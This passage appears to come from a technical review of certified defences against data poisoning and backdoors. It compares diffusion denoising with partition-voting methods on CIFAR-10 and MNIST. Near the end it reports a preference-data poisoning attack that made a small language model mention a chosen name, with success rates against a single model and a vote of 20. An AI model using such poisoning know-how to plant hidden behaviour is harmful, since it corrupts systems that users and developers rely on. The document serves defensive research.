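In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) had already criticised RAB, an earlier smoothing method, for the same weakness. RAB's largest reported certificate, for a set of 13,007 handwritten digits, allowed a total change of only 2 across all the images.

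Training also takes a lot of computation. Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 small CIFAR-10 classifiers at 15 seconds each, which took 1.7 days on one A100, a data-centre graphics card. The classifiers' clean accuracy ranged from 92% at the lowest noise level to 58% at the highest.

### Tests against seven attacks

Hong and colleagues also tested the defence against existing attacks and found that even a single training run can protect against them. They ran each attack 100 times on CIFAR-10, altering up to 500 images by at most 16 steps. Four attacks were targeted: feature collision, convex polytope, bullseye polytope and gradient matching. The other three were clean-label backdoors, including Sleeper Agent, which works on models trained from scratch.

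The table shows the poison success rate and clean accuracy for three of the seven attacks when the attacker knew the victim's model. Bullseye polytope attacked a pretrained network, and the other two attacked networks trained from scratch.

| Noise level σ | Bullseye polytope: success | Accuracy | Gradient matching: success | Accuracy | Sleeper Agent: success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
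| No defence | 100% | 93.5% | 65% | 92.3% | 35% | 92.4% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 93.3% | 9% | 86.5% | 17% | 86.1% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 92.7% | 3% | 71.9% | 8% | 73.0% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 90.8% | 9% | 46.0% | 9.5% | 47.0% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 87.6% | 7% | 41.3% | 10% | 39.7% |

For the pretrained network, a little noise stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. For networks trained from scratch, the abstract's claim of a "negligible drop" in accuracy is wrong, since even the lowest noise level reduced it by about six points. That level also failed to stop attacks when Hong and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of each perturbation instead of its size at each pixel. Gradient matching still succeeded 54% of the time, and Sleeper Agent's success rate rose from 40.5% to 66.5%.

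PureGen's usual 75 steps correspond to a σ of about 0.26, yet its classifiers kept about 91% accuracy when trained from scratch. One likely reason is that PureGen removes the noise in 75 passes through the network, whereas Hong and colleagues use one. Since the proof allows any fixed denoiser, the diffusion version of PureGen could have the same certificate if the defender trained many classifiers on independently purified copies and let them vote. At the published 7,871 seconds per purification and training run, 1,000 classifiers would take 91 days on the same hardware.

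The certificate cannot explain the low success rates in the table, because the attacks were far larger than any certified radius. Hong and colleagues acknowledge the gap and suggest that either the attacks are weak or the certificate is loose. They note that when attacks alter test images instead, practical attacks come within a few percentage points of the certified worst case. The poisons in their tests were not designed to survive denoising, so the gap is probably due in part to weak attacks.

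### Voting among models trained on separate data

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), by Levine and Feizi, splits the training set into separate groups, trains one classifier on each, and takes a vote. It needs neither noise nor a generative model. DPA assigns each example to a group using a hash, a number computed from that example alone. For images, the sum of the pixel values is enough. Adding a poisoned example therefore cannot move any other example to a different group.

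Each added or removed example changes one group, one classifier and at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the leading class to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. Adding or removing k examples therefore cannot overturn a lead of 2k + 1 votes.

Suppose 50 classifiers vote on a picture, with 30 votes for "frog", 13 for "dog" and 7 for other classes. Each poisoned example can switch at most one vote, which reduces the 17-vote lead by at most two. After eight poisoned examples, "frog" still leads by at least 22 to 21, but a ninth could make it 21 to 22. Altering an existing image counts as removing one example and adding another, and the two may belong to different groups, so one altered image can switch two votes. The same lead therefore guarantees protection against only four altered images, however the attacker changes them and their labels.

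The certificate has no chance of statistical error, provided that training always gives the same classifier for the same group. Levine and Feizi ensure this by sorting each group and fixing the random seeds. The defender can count the votes of classifiers trained on the suspect data without having a clean copy, because if no set of eight changes can overturn the result, undoing an attacker's eight changes cannot overturn it either.

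The last column of the next table gives the number of added or removed examples at which half of all test images were still correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Classifiers | Clean accuracy | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
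| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |

More classifiers allow larger leads in the vote, but each has fewer examples to learn from. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained on a group of 1,000 images reached 56% accuracy, while one trained on a group of 200 reached 35%. Digits are easier to classify, so small groups are enough and the certificates are much larger.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the certificates obtained from the same data by using each example to train several classifiers in a structured way. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on all such methods. If a learner needs at least n clean examples to predict accurately, the number of poisoned examples that a training set of N examples can tolerate is at most proportional to N/n. If this is right, DPA with the most data-efficient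 learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and larger certificates would have to come mainly from learners that need fewer examples.

### Size of change or number of examples

The two approaches protect against different attackers, so their certificates are not measured on the same scale. Levine and Feizi also propose a version of DPA for label-flipping attacks, in which every classifier is trained on all the images but only its own group's labels. The table compares the three methods on CIFAR-10.

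| Method | What the certificate limits | What the attacker must leave alone | Clean accuracy | Extent of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoising | Combined size of changes to all training images | Labels and test images | 58–92% | Total length of at most 3.2σ |
| DPA, 50 classifiers | Number of examples added or removed | Nothing in the training set | 70.2% | 9 for half of test images |
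| DPA for flipped labels, 1,000 classifiers | Number of labels changed | Training images | 89.0% | 392 for half of test images |

Replacing one frog image with a completely different picture could exceed any certified radius in the first row, but it counts as only two changes under DPA. If an attacker altered every image by a tiny amount, DPA would offer no guarantee, while smoothing's guarantee would still hold if the total change was small enough. Neither certificate covers the common attack on 500 images, which counts as 1,000 changes under DPA. Indiscriminate poison, the problem ECLIPSE addresses, can alter all 50,000 images and is even further beyond what the certificates cover.

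DPA can cover backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out. If the winning class leads by enough votes on an image with a trigger, the result is guaranteed to be the same as it would be with clean training data. This helps only if the trigger does not already fool classifiers trained on clean data.

Hong and colleagues compared their defence with run-off election, a more recent voting method that trains 250 classifiers. Against gradient matching, models trained with their defence had 86.5% accuracy and the attack succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 70.2% and 10% for run-off election. But the figures for their defence are from the lowest noise level, where the certificate covers almost nothing, so the comparison does not show that diffusion gives a better guarantee.

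Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine the two kinds of limit. Their attacker can alter a limited number of examples, each by a limited amount, with separate limits on changes to labels and to the test input. The defender trains each classifier on a random sample of the data with noise added. If 5 of 50,000 images are poisoned and each classifier trains on 1,000 random draws, about 90% of the classifiers never receive a poisoned image, so the noise matters only for the rest. Rose and Oprea prove a numerical upper limit on the divergence between the randomised versions of the clean and poisoned training sets, and turn that limit into a certificate. ECLIPSE's theorem shows only that a similar divergence does not grow.

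Voting certificates may also understate the protection, because they assume that one poisoned example can control a classifier completely. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead calculates how many flipped labels each classifier can withstand. This gives much tighter certificates, and robust classifiers need only a few groups.

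*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends voting to language models and tests it against an actual attack. The attacker manipulated 10% of a dataset of human preferences to make a small model mention a chosen name or topic. For one name, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model and 1.5% of the time against a vote among 20. With that much poison, most or all of the 20 models probably trained on some of it, so the certificate would not have applied.

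A defender could combine voting with a purifier such as PureGen and keep the voting certificate. The purifier would have to be trained on separate data and process each image independently, so that a poisoned example still affected only one group. The certificate would cover a few arbitrary changes to the training set, while purification might stop attacks that faintly perturb many more images, though without a guarantee. Accuracy would probably fall, because each classifier would train on a small group of slightly degraded images.
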